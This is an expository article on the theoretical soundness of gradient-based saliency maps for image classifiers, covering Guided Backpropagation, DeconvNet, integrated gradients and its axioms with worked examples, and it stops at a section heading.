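# The theoretical soundness of gradient-based saliency maps: Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients

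## Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation, 2013–2016

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each feature of an input, meant to show how each feature affects one output of a neural network. Researchers also call the scores an attribution. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the image. Researchers want these maps because a classifier can give right answers for bad reasons. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) cites the example of a network that used the snow in pictures to tell wolves from huskies, and a good map would have highlighted that snow.

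Gradient-based saliency maps are made by propagating a class score backward through the network to the pixels. Most of the theoretical doubt about them concerns two methods. Guided Backpropagation (GBP), from 2014, produces very clear maps, but their clarity turned out to depend more on the image than on the network's decision. Integrated gradients, from 2017, came with an axiomatic justification that later work disputed. Both methods build on the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used to make saliency maps for large image classifiers.

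### The gradient of a logit

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a bank of small learned filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, applies the function max(0, t) to every response, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Many networks add max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After several such rounds, the final layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

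Write $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ at image $x$. If the classifier were linear, explaining it would be easy:

$$S_c(x) = w_c \cdot x + b_c$$

Each entry of the weight vector $w_c$ is the amount by which the logit changes when the corresponding pixel rises by one unit. That vector is also the gradient of the logit, the list of its partial derivatives, and it is the same at every image. A deep network is far from linear, so Simonyan and colleagues replaced it near a given image $x_0$ by its first-order Taylor approximation, which has the same form with

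$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling, the approximation is exact for changes small enough that no ReLU switches on or off and every max-pooling unit still selects the same input. For larger changes, it can be very inaccurate.

Backpropagation computes this gradient. It applies the chain rule from the output downward, one layer at a time, and training uses the same procedure to find out how to adjust the weights. For a saliency map the weights stay fixed and the pass continues down to the pixels. The gradient map then takes the absolute value of each entry and, in a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three channels. The sign disappears at this step: a bright pixel is one to which the logit is sensitive, whichever way it pushes. (Many papers call this particular map "the saliency map", as if there were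 no other.)

Simonyan and colleagues used logits, since a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. They claimed that the map ranks pixels by their influence on the class score, and they expected the high-ranking pixels to lie on the object. To test this expectation, they used the maps as seeds for a colour-segmentation algorithm and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Although their network had never trained on object positions, it beat their fully supervised entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0%. Large gradients therefore do tend to fall on objects, but we cannot tell from a localisation score whether they fall on the pixels that the network relied on.

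A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would drop if the input were set to zero, and found that it gave much better pictures than the gradient alone. They also showed that for piecewise linear networks it is equivalent to one form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), provided LRP accounts for the bias terms. LRP works backward from the output and divides the output score among the units of each layer.

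### Three ways back through a ReLU

A month before the gradient map appeared, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented a different way to trace a unit's activation back to the pixels. The method was meant to find what input pattern had caused a given activation in an intermediate layer. It sets all other activations in that layer to zero and runs the network in reverse, as a deconvolutional network or DeconvNet. Each reversed layer first unpools, putting each value back where the forward pass found the maximum (the recorded locations are called "switches"). It then rectifies, setting negative values to zero, and finally filters with flipped copies of the learned filters. Because filtering comes last, the values that reach the pixels can still be negative.

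Backpropagation uses the same flipped filters at convolutional layers and the same switches at max-pooling layers as DeconvNet. Simonyan and colleagues noticed this and concluded that DeconvNet differs from the gradient only at the ReLU. The next year, in *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two ReLU rules into a third, which they called guided backpropagation.

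The same notation describes all three. Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass. In the backward pass, let $R$ be the signal the ReLU receives from the layer above and $T$ the signal it passes to the layer below. The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

$$\text{Gradient:}\quad T = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0]$$

$$\text{DeconvNet:}\quad T = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

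$$\text{GBP:}\quad T = R\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R>0]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[R>0]$ is the backward ReLU. Only the first rule gives the derivative of a function. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that DeconvNet and GBP compute an "imputed version" of the gradient. The Taylor argument therefore supports only the gradient map. A linear model cannot help to choose among the rules either. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) points out that all three reduce to the same weight vector when there are no ReLUs.

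The evidence for DeconvNet and GBP consisted of the pictures they produced and some indirect checks. Zeiler and Fergus held that their projections show which parts of an image are discriminative. They slid a grey square over test images and found that a feature map's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. They also used the projections to find faults in an existing network, and improved its accuracy by shrinking its first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and reducing their stride from 4 to 2. This is decent evidence for units in the middle of the network, which each respond to a limited pattern in a limited patch, but it does not carry over to class logits. Zeiler and Fergus themselves noted that the switches are specific to one image, so a projection resembles a small piece of that image.

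Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without pooling layers, so there were no switches, and DeconvNet produced no sharp structure for the higher layers. GBP discards negative gradients because, they argued, these belong to neurons that lower the activation being visualized. It gave sharp images with or without switches. To compare the methods fairly, they added max-pooling to the network after training, which gave DeconvNet its switches. As a control, they also ran the methods on a different network that had been trained with pooling. GBP looked cleaner on both networks. They judged the results by eye on a handful of images, and claimed only that GBP gave sharper visualizations of "descriptive image regions" than earlier methods.

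### A network with three units

A network small enough to work by hand makes the difference between the rules plain. Let the input have two pixels and let the hidden layer have three units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$$

At $x = (1,1)$, the first two units both have the value 3, and the third is off because its input is −1. Let the first logit be $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$. The three units then receive its coefficients, 1, −1 and 1, as signals from the layer above.

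The gradient passes a signal through every unit that is on, so it adds the weights of $h_1$ and subtracts those of $h_2$, which gives (2,1) − (1,2) = (1,−1). GBP also requires the signal to be positive, which removes $h_2$ and leaves (2,1). DeconvNet requires only a positive signal, so it keeps $h_1$ and $h_3$, even though $h_3$ is off at this input, and gives (2,1) + (−1,0) = (1,1). The rest of the table uses two more logits on the same hidden units.

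| Logit | Value at (1,1) | Gradient | GBP | DeconvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1 - h_2 + h_3$ | 0 | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| $2h_1 - 3h_2 + h_3$ | −3 | (1, −4) | (4, 2) | (3, 2) |
| $-h_1 + h_2$ | 0 | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The gradient changes direction between the two logits, and for the second logit, the second pixel matters four times as much as the first. The GBP map keeps its direction and doubles in length, from (2,1) to (4,2). Software rescales a map before drawing it, so both maps produce the same picture, and a viewer can't tell that the second pixel affects the two logits so differently.

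GBP also gets the sign wrong. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the first logit from 0 to −0.1, as the gradient predicts, but GBP gives that pixel a score of +1. The second pixel raises this logit through $h_1$ and lowers it twice as strongly through $h_2$, and GBP ignores the second path. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this inability to register negative influence a clear drawback of both GBP and DeconvNet.

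Gradient times input works well here. For the second logit it gives (1,−4), which sums to the logit's value of −3. Setting the second pixel to zero raises that logit by exactly 4, from −3 to 1. The attributions match these values because the network has no bias terms and no ReLU changes state as the pixel goes to zero.

DeconvNet's ReLU rule does not use the forward pass, so in this network, which has no pooling, it would return (1,1) for the first logit at every input. Any information about a particular image in a DeconvNet map must therefore come from the pooling switches.

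The GBP rule alone does not make a map insensitive to the class. For the third logit, the signs of the two coefficients are reversed, so GBP keeps $h_2$ instead of $h_1$, and the second pixel is now brighter. A GBP map changes direction when the mix of positive coefficients changes. Class insensitivity therefore requires a reason why the positive part should be much the same for every class in a large network. Nie and colleagues did not offer one until 2018, when they proved that GBP approximately reproduces the image in a network with many random filters.

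### Early warnings

Signs of a problem appeared well before that theorem. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) objected that people were judging heat maps by eye, and proposed testing a map by perturbing regions of the image in the order it ranks them. On three image collections, LRP did better on this test than the gradient map or DeconvNet. The comparison did not include GBP.

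In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) drew GBP maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from the same photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly identical. Their own method, Grad-CAM, averages the gradient over each feature map in the last convolutional layer and adds the maps together, weighted by those averages. The result is blurry, but it highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer". They then multiplied it pixel by pixel with the GBP map to combine Grad-CAM's localization with GBP's fine detail. They found GBP less noisy than DeconvNet, but in a test with online workers, people identified the category a map was meant to show in only 44.44% of cases with GBP, compared with 53.33% with DeconvNet and 61.23% with the combined map.

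*Salient deconvolutional networks*, by Mahendran and Vedaldi, is the most thorough early study and dates from the same year. It treated the existing methods as members of one family and varied the parts. It combined two ways to reverse max-pooling (using switches, or putting each value in the centre of its neighbourhood) with four ways to reverse a ReLU (the gradient rule, the DeconvNet rule, both together, or no change), giving eight reversed networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi call the plain gradient SaliNet and the version with both ReLU rules, which is in effect the GBP rule, DeSaliNet.

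They first applied all eight versions to a photograph of a trilobite. Edges and shapes appeared only in the four with a backward ReLU. Switches improved clarity a little, but DeSaliNet without them was arguably crisper than DeconvNet with them. So the sharp outlines that made GBP attractive came from the backward ReLU, the step that departs from the gradient.

Their next experiment, the important one, tested whether the map characterizes the neuron it is meant to explain. A reversed network takes two inputs, the choice of neuron and what Mahendran and Vedaldi call bottleneck information, which is the record from the forward pass of which ReLUs were on and which pixels the max pooling selected. They kept this record fixed for an image of a house and changed the neuron, using first the most active one, then another at random, then a random positive mixture of all of them. If the map characterizes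 the neuron, it should change too. It barely did, least of all in the deeper layers, including the final layer, where each neuron is the logit of a class. They interpreted this to mean that the gradient and the GBP-like map pick out whatever foreground object the network has detected, regardless of which class is chosen.

To explain how a record of on-off states could produce a recognizable image, they compared it to phase in a Fourier transform. If one keeps the phases of an image's frequency components and randomizes their strengths, the image's edges survive. ReLU states and switches likewise record position and polarity but not intensity. They also trained a second network to reconstruct the input from this record, to measure how much of the image it contains. With both ReLU states and switches, the network's error was 15% lower than with switches alone and 46% lower than with ReLU states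 alone.

These findings count against the plain gradient too, but the literature is inconsistent on this point. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi among those who had observed that the gradient map is very sensitive to the class while GBP and DeconvNet are not. However, the figure in Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 paper shows all three maps hardly changing with the class. Nie and colleagues also measured this on 10,000 images with VGG-16, and found that the average distance between maps for two random logits was much larger for the gradient than for the other two methods. Both results may well be right. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared a few maps by eye, on a different network. A gradient map is a diffuse cloud of specks, which can stay over the same object while the individual specks change. A pixel-by-pixel distance would register every one of those changes. If so, the gradient does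 respond to the class, but in a form that a person looking at the map can hardly use.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the maps were useful for segmenting objects. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn object outlines, they used each map to start a segmentation algorithm and measured the overlap with the true outline. With the network AlexNet, the gradient reached 57.07%. DeSaliNet's maps were sharper but did no better, at 55.57%. Both scores were close to the 57.3% of an earlier system that had far more supervision. DeconvNet got 48.26%, hardly better than the 46.27% from a fixed blob that ignored the image. More than half of the object categories were not among those the network had trained on, which suggests that the maps find objects in general.

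### Three questions about soundness

A saliency map can be sound in several senses, and much of the later argument comes from people testing for one sense and drawing conclusions about another.

If a map stays the same after the learned weights are replaced with random ones, it cannot be evidence of what the network learned. Mahendran and Vedaldi found this for one property of the map, the extent of the lit area, which followed from the architecture and remained when they randomized the filters. Dependence on the trained model does not make a map correct, though. The GBP map in the three-unit network changes when the weights of $h_1$ change, but it still gets the sign of the second pixel wrong.

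Saliency maps can also be judged by whether they satisfy stated axioms. One of these, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a reference input, called the baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network whose output is 0.5 at the baseline (0,0) and 0.1 at (−1,−1). At (−1,−1) the gradient is zero for both pixels because a ReLU is inactive, so gradient times input is also zero and leaves the whole drop of 0.4 unexplained. Integrated gradients was designed to avoid such failures. Axioms are appealing because very little else constrains an explanation. Wang and colleagues observe that there is one prediction but as many unknown scores as pixels, so infinitely many sets of scores will add up correctly. They also warn that the axioms may not be enough to guarantee a useful explanation.

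The third question is whether a person can learn from the map how the model behaves, such as which class the evidence favours or what happens to the logit when part of the image changes. The workers who tried to name the category behind a GBP map were answering a version of this question, and Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square to address another for units in the middle of the network. The answer depends on the size of the change. In Shrikumar's network, the zero gradient is correct for a tiny change at (−1,−1) but wrong as an explanation of why the output is not 0.5.

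## Integrated gradients and its axioms, 2017

Integrated gradients (IG) grew out of a criticism of the gradient map. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), three researchers at Google, made a gradient map for a photograph that GoogleNet, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the map's bright pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it, so either the network relied on that background or the gradient was a poor measure of importance. When they blacked out those parts of the image and ran the network again, the label stayed the same and the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the gradient was a poor measure of importance for this image.

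### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues traced the fault to saturation, the flattening of a network's output near the input. They took thirty random ImageNet images, multiplied all the pixel values by a factor α, and recorded the probability of the top class as α went from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). Every curve rose and then levelled off, most of them by α = 0.2. The softmax function flattens high scores by design, but the logits and the activations in the intermediate layers levelled off too. At full brightness, then, the score barely changes with α, and the gradient reflects only these small changes. In the reflex-camera image, the gradients at low brightness were far larger and highlighted the camera.

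The following year, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reduced the problem to one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only $x$ could have caused the increase. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so gradient times input is also 0.

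### The formula

IG averages the gradient over the whole way from the baseline to the input. Let $F$ be the output under study, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from baseline to input. With a black baseline, the image brightens just as it does in the saturation experiment. The integral is the average slope along the line, and multiplying it by the factor in front gives an amount of change. In the one-ReLU example, the point at α is 2α. The slope is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

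Sundararajan and colleagues argued that an attribution needs a baseline because when people blame a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. They recommended a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, an all-zero embedding vector (an embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word). The attributions depend on the choice of baseline.

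In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each point requires one ordinary gradient computation, and the network needs no modification. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

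There is a simple way to see whether $m$ is large enough. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the line is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The user adds up the scores, compares the total with the actual change in output, and raises the number of steps, $m$, if they disagree. With five steps, the one-ReLU function has slope 1 at 0.4 and 0.8 and slope 0 at 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the approximate score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, while the actual change is 1. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. The check covers only the total, so it can miss errors in two features that cancel each other out.

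The derivation assumes that $F$ has a gradient along the line, but a ReLU network has kinks where the gradient does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $F$ be continuous and that the kinks take up no volume in the input space. This condition is slightly too weak, because the line also takes up no volume and can run along a kink. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), where the partial derivatives do not exist at any point of the path. A program would still return scores. If it computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$ and takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, it attributes the whole output to the second feature, and the scores still pass the completeness check.

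### The axioms

The 2017 paper defends IG mainly with axioms, which are properties its authors thought any good attribution should have. The notation $A_i(x,x',F)$ means the score that a method gives to feature $i$.

*Sensitivity (a)* requires that if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(x,x',F) \neq 0$. In the one-ReLU example, the gradient violates this axiom at $x=2$.

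*Completeness* requires the scores $A_i(x,x',F)$ to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and it is the property behind the check on $m$. If a model sets a customer's insurance premium 200 dollars above the premium at the baseline, the scores must add up to 200 dollars. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this most valuable where people use the number itself, as with a premium, and less so where they only want the top label. They also treated completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity (a). This holds for IG because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives zero to every unchanged feature, so if only one feature changes, it receives the whole difference. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that this does not hold for attribution methods in general, since a method could satisfy completeness by crediting a feature that did not change.

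*Sensitivity (b)*, which economists call the dummy axiom, conversely requires that $A_i(x,x',F) = 0$ if $F$ does not depend on $x_i$. For $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2$, the second feature must receive zero attribution. IG satisfies the axiom because it integrates the partial derivative of $F$ with respect to $x_i$, which is zero everywhere.

*Implementation invariance* requires networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. If $F(z)=G(z)$ for every input $z$, then $A(x,x',F)=A(x,x',G)$. For example, one network might output a number $x$ unchanged while another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which also equals $x$. Training can reach different weights for the same function depending on where it starts, and Sundararajan and colleagues did not want an explanation to depend on which weights it reached. IG satisfies this axiom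 because it uses only the gradient of the function.

*Symmetry preservation* requires that $A_i = A_j$ whenever swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$ and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. For $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), both features equal α on the straight line, so both partial derivatives also equal α, and each integrates to 1/2. The two scores are therefore equal, and they sum to 1, the rise in the output.

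*Linearity* requires that a weighted sum of two models receive the same weighted sum of their attributions:

$$A(x,x',aF+bG) = a\,A(x,x',F) + b\,A(x,x',G)$$

For the same baseline and input, IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for $x_1x_2$ and (1, 0) for $x_1$ alone. By linearity, it must give (4, 1) for $2x_1x_2 + 3x_1$. These attributions sum to 5, the function's value at (1,1).

### Where Guided Backpropagation and other methods fail

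Sundararajan and colleagues considered sensitivity (a) and implementation invariance fundamental, and argued that most earlier methods violate one or the other. They said the gradient, DeconvNet and GBP violate sensitivity (a), while LRP and DeepLift violate implementation invariance. DeepLift, by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline.

Their counterexamples use two networks:

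$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1 < 1$, where both networks output 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. Let the baseline be (0,0) and the input (3,1), where the output is 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the output stays at 0 until the halfway point, and the gradient is (1,−1) for the rest of the way. IG therefore gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

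DeepLift replaces the slope of each ReLU with a discrete slope, the change in its output between baseline and input divided by the change in its input. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the discrete slope is 1/2 and the scores are (1.5, −0.5), as with IG. In $g$, the inner ReLU on $x_1 - 1$ has a discrete slope of 2/3, the outer one has a slope of 1, and the scores are (2, −1). Both pairs sum to 1, but the threshold shrinks both scores in $f$ and only the score of $x_1$ in $g$.

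"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) explains its counterexample by stating that the chain rule fails for discrete slopes. This is wrong for a single chain of quantities, because the intermediate differences cancel and the discrete slopes multiply correctly. The problem arises when a unit has several inputs and its discrete slope depends on all of them together, as with the outer ReLU in $f$. The counterexample is sound despite the error in the explanation.

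GBP fails on the same network $f$. With (3,0) as the baseline instead, only $x_2$ changes on the way to (3,1), and the output falls from 2 to 1. GBP still gives $x_2$ a score of zero, because the signal that reaches the ReLU on $x_2$ is −1 and the backward ReLU discards it. GBP and DeconvNet both give $x_2$ a score of zero at every input to this network.

In the main text, Sundararajan and colleagues give a different reason: DeconvNet and GBP both pass a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU was on in the forward pass, so they fail where the gradient fails. This cannot be right for DeconvNet, whose ReLU rule ignores the forward pass. It also understates the problem with GBP. The gradient breaks sensitivity (a) where the function is flat, but GBP can also break it where the function slopes. For example, GBP gives the input of the one-ReLU function a score of zero at $x = 0.5$, where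 the gradient is 1.

GBP also violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed this in 2016, although the 2017 paper does not repeat the claim. The two ways of computing $x$ show the violation. At $x=-1$, GBP gives 1 for the network that passes $x$ straight through, but 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, because the first unit is off and the second receives a negative signal.

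GBP is not linear either. In the three-unit network used earlier to compare the ReLU rules, the logits $h_1-h_2+h_3$ and $-h_1+h_2$ have the GBP maps (2,1) and (1,2) at the input (1,1). The logits sum to $h_3$, which is inactive at this input and has the map (0,0), but their maps sum to (3,3).

### Path methods and cost sharing

IG passes all of these tests, but so might other methods, and Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to show that their choice was not arbitrary. They began by widening the definition. Let γ be any path from baseline to input, with $\gamma(0)=x'$ and $\gamma(1)=x$. A path method integrates the gradient along it:

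$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

IG is the path method that uses a straight line. Every path method satisfies completeness, by the same chain-rule argument as before, but different paths divide the total differently among the inputs. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2$ and $x_1$ moves first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, so $x_1$ receives no attribution. When $x_2$ then moves, $x_1$ is already 1, so $x_2$ receives attribution for the entire increase.

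| Path from (0,0) to (1,1) | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Economists had studied the same integrals as a way to divide costs. When several users share a facility, and a function $C(q)$ gives the total cost of meeting their demands $q$, they must decide how much each user pays. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with a continuum of players, and a few years later Billera, Heath and Raanan applied it to telephone charges. According to Samet and Tauman's *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* (1982), Cornell University adopted the scheme for its internal telephone bills. The Aumann-Shapley price for each demand is its average marginal cost as all demands grow in fixed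 proportions from zero to $q$. Multiplying this price by the quantity demanded gives the IG formula with a zero baseline.

Samet and Tauman also showed how this price is related to the plain gradient. They imposed four axioms: prices do not depend on the units of measurement, goods with the same effect on cost have the same price, prices add up when costs do, and no price is negative if more output never costs less. Every pricing rule that meets them has the form

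$$P_i(C,q) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial q_i}(tq)\,d\mu(t)$$

where μ is a set of nonnegative weights on the points of the line. With all the weight at the end point, $t=1$, the rule is marginal-cost pricing, which corresponds to the gradient at the input. With equal weight everywhere, it is Aumann-Shapley pricing.

If payments must also cover the total cost exactly, only equal weights work. For example, if the one-ReLU function represents a cost, the total is 1, but payments recover 0 with all the weight at the end point and 2 with double weight on the first half of the line and none on the second. The same restriction applies to IG, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) notes that uneven weights along the path generally destroy completeness.

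Samet and Tauman's rules all use the straight-line path, but the result that Sundararajan and colleagues borrowed also covers other paths. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive cost-sharing methods can be represented as sums of path methods. In the version that Lundstrom and colleagues restate, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any coordinate. Sundararajan and colleagues adapted this result for attribution. Their Proposition 2 is that any attribution method that always satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance must be a path method. They gave no new proof and remarked only that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. Lundstrom and colleagues later objected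 that network outputs can fall as inputs rise, while costs never fall as demand rises.

### Why the straight path

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the simplest path and, they claimed, the only one whose path method preserves symmetry.

They proved the second claim by contradiction. Suppose that a path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$ is not straight. Then at some point two features have different values, say $x_i > x_j$. Let $a$ be the value at which they were last equal and $b$ the value at which they are next equal. The proof constructs a function that equals $(x_i-a)(x_j-a)$ during this stretch of the path and is constant before and after it. This function is symmetric in the two features, so a symmetry-preserving method must give them equal scores.

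Features $i$ and $j$ get unequal scores, for the same reason as on the curve in the table. In a plot of $x_j$ against $x_i$, the score of $i$ is the area beneath the path and the score of $j$ is the area on the other side. If the path stays on one side of the diagonal, these areas are unequal, and the feature that lags behind gets the larger score. The proof has to isolate a single stretch because a path that strayed equally to both sides could give equal scores for the plain product.

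The argument therefore has two steps: the axioms lead to path methods, and symmetry then narrows these to the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report later counterexamples to both steps. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves noted one exception, the Shapley-Shubik method, which also satisfies all the axioms if a method may average over several paths. It switches the features from baseline to input value one at a time, records the change in output at each switch, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

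IG and Shapley-Shubik can assign credit differently. Let $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller feature, so IG gives it credit for the whole increase of 1 in $F$. Under Shapley-Shubik, whichever feature switches second gets the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring either answer seemed "somewhat subjective". They had stronger practical objections to Shapley-Shubik. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try them all. Even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, compared with 20 to 300 gradient computations for IG. The method also runs the network on mixtures of image and baseline unlike anything in its training data, which they suspected would distort the scores.

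In the economic literature, Friedman and Moulin's *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* examines which further axioms single out each of several additive methods that satisfy the dummy axiom. Aumann-Shapley pricing is the method that does not depend on units and charges average cost when the goods are homogeneous. The random-order values, which include Shapley-Shubik, also do not depend on units, but they are monotonic in demand, so a user who asks for more never pays less.

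IG lacks that last property. In the example with the minimum, if $x_1$ rises from 1 to 4 while $x_2$ stays at 3, the output rises from 1 to 3. But $x_2$ is now the smaller feature all along the line, so the score of $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0. Anyone who assumes that a larger score means the feature has a stronger effect on the output would be misled here, although IG satisfies every axiom on the 2017 list.

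### Axioms instead of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available experiments. Samek and colleagues had proposed perturbing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the score falls. But the altered images can look unnatural, and the score may fall only because the network has never seen anything like them. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. However, context can matter too. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also marked the leaf, which the network may well have used. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no test that could distinguish among errors caused by the perturbed data, the model and the attribution method.

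They had been less strict the year before. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* includes a perturbation test on 150 random images, in which they removed the top 5,000 pixels, 100 at a time. The score fell further when they ranked pixels by IG than by the gradient. They added the same warning about unnatural images, which applies equally to the blacked-out camera photograph that began their case against the gradient. That photograph is still better evidence than the test, because the network became slightly more confident, which the image's unnaturalness can hardly explain.

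The empirical support in the 2017 paper consists mostly of examples. IG's image maps looked better than those from gradient times input. In a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, IG showed that the word "charles" pushed the model towards yes-or-no, which is plainly an accident of the training data. The most convincing example is a chemistry network, because the network's design confirmed what the scores had suggested, independently of any judgement about how an explanation ought to look. IG gave identical scores to atoms in the same molecule that were bonded to different neighbours, and Sundararajan and colleagues then found that the architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

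Axioms are still a standard for comparing attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, prefer them because a statement such as "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem and holds on every benchmark. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a new path method, checks it against each axiom, and acknowledges the one the method fails.

In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues made the larger claim that the axiomatic approach rules out artifacts of the attribution method. Their own example with the minimum function counts against this. IG and Shapley-Shubik both satisfy the axioms, but for the same model and data, IG gives (1, 0) and Shapley-Shubik gives (1/2, 1/2), so the difference must come from the method.

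## The 2018 proof that Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

GBP had no axiomatic justification, and until 2018 the evidence against it consisted of small counterexamples and maps that barely changed with the class. Nie and colleagues then explained mathematically why its maps are sharp and why the class hardly matters. They analysed a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a map of what it has learned should look like noise. They showed that the GBP map instead approximates the input image, whichever logit it is supposed to explain.

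### A network with random weights

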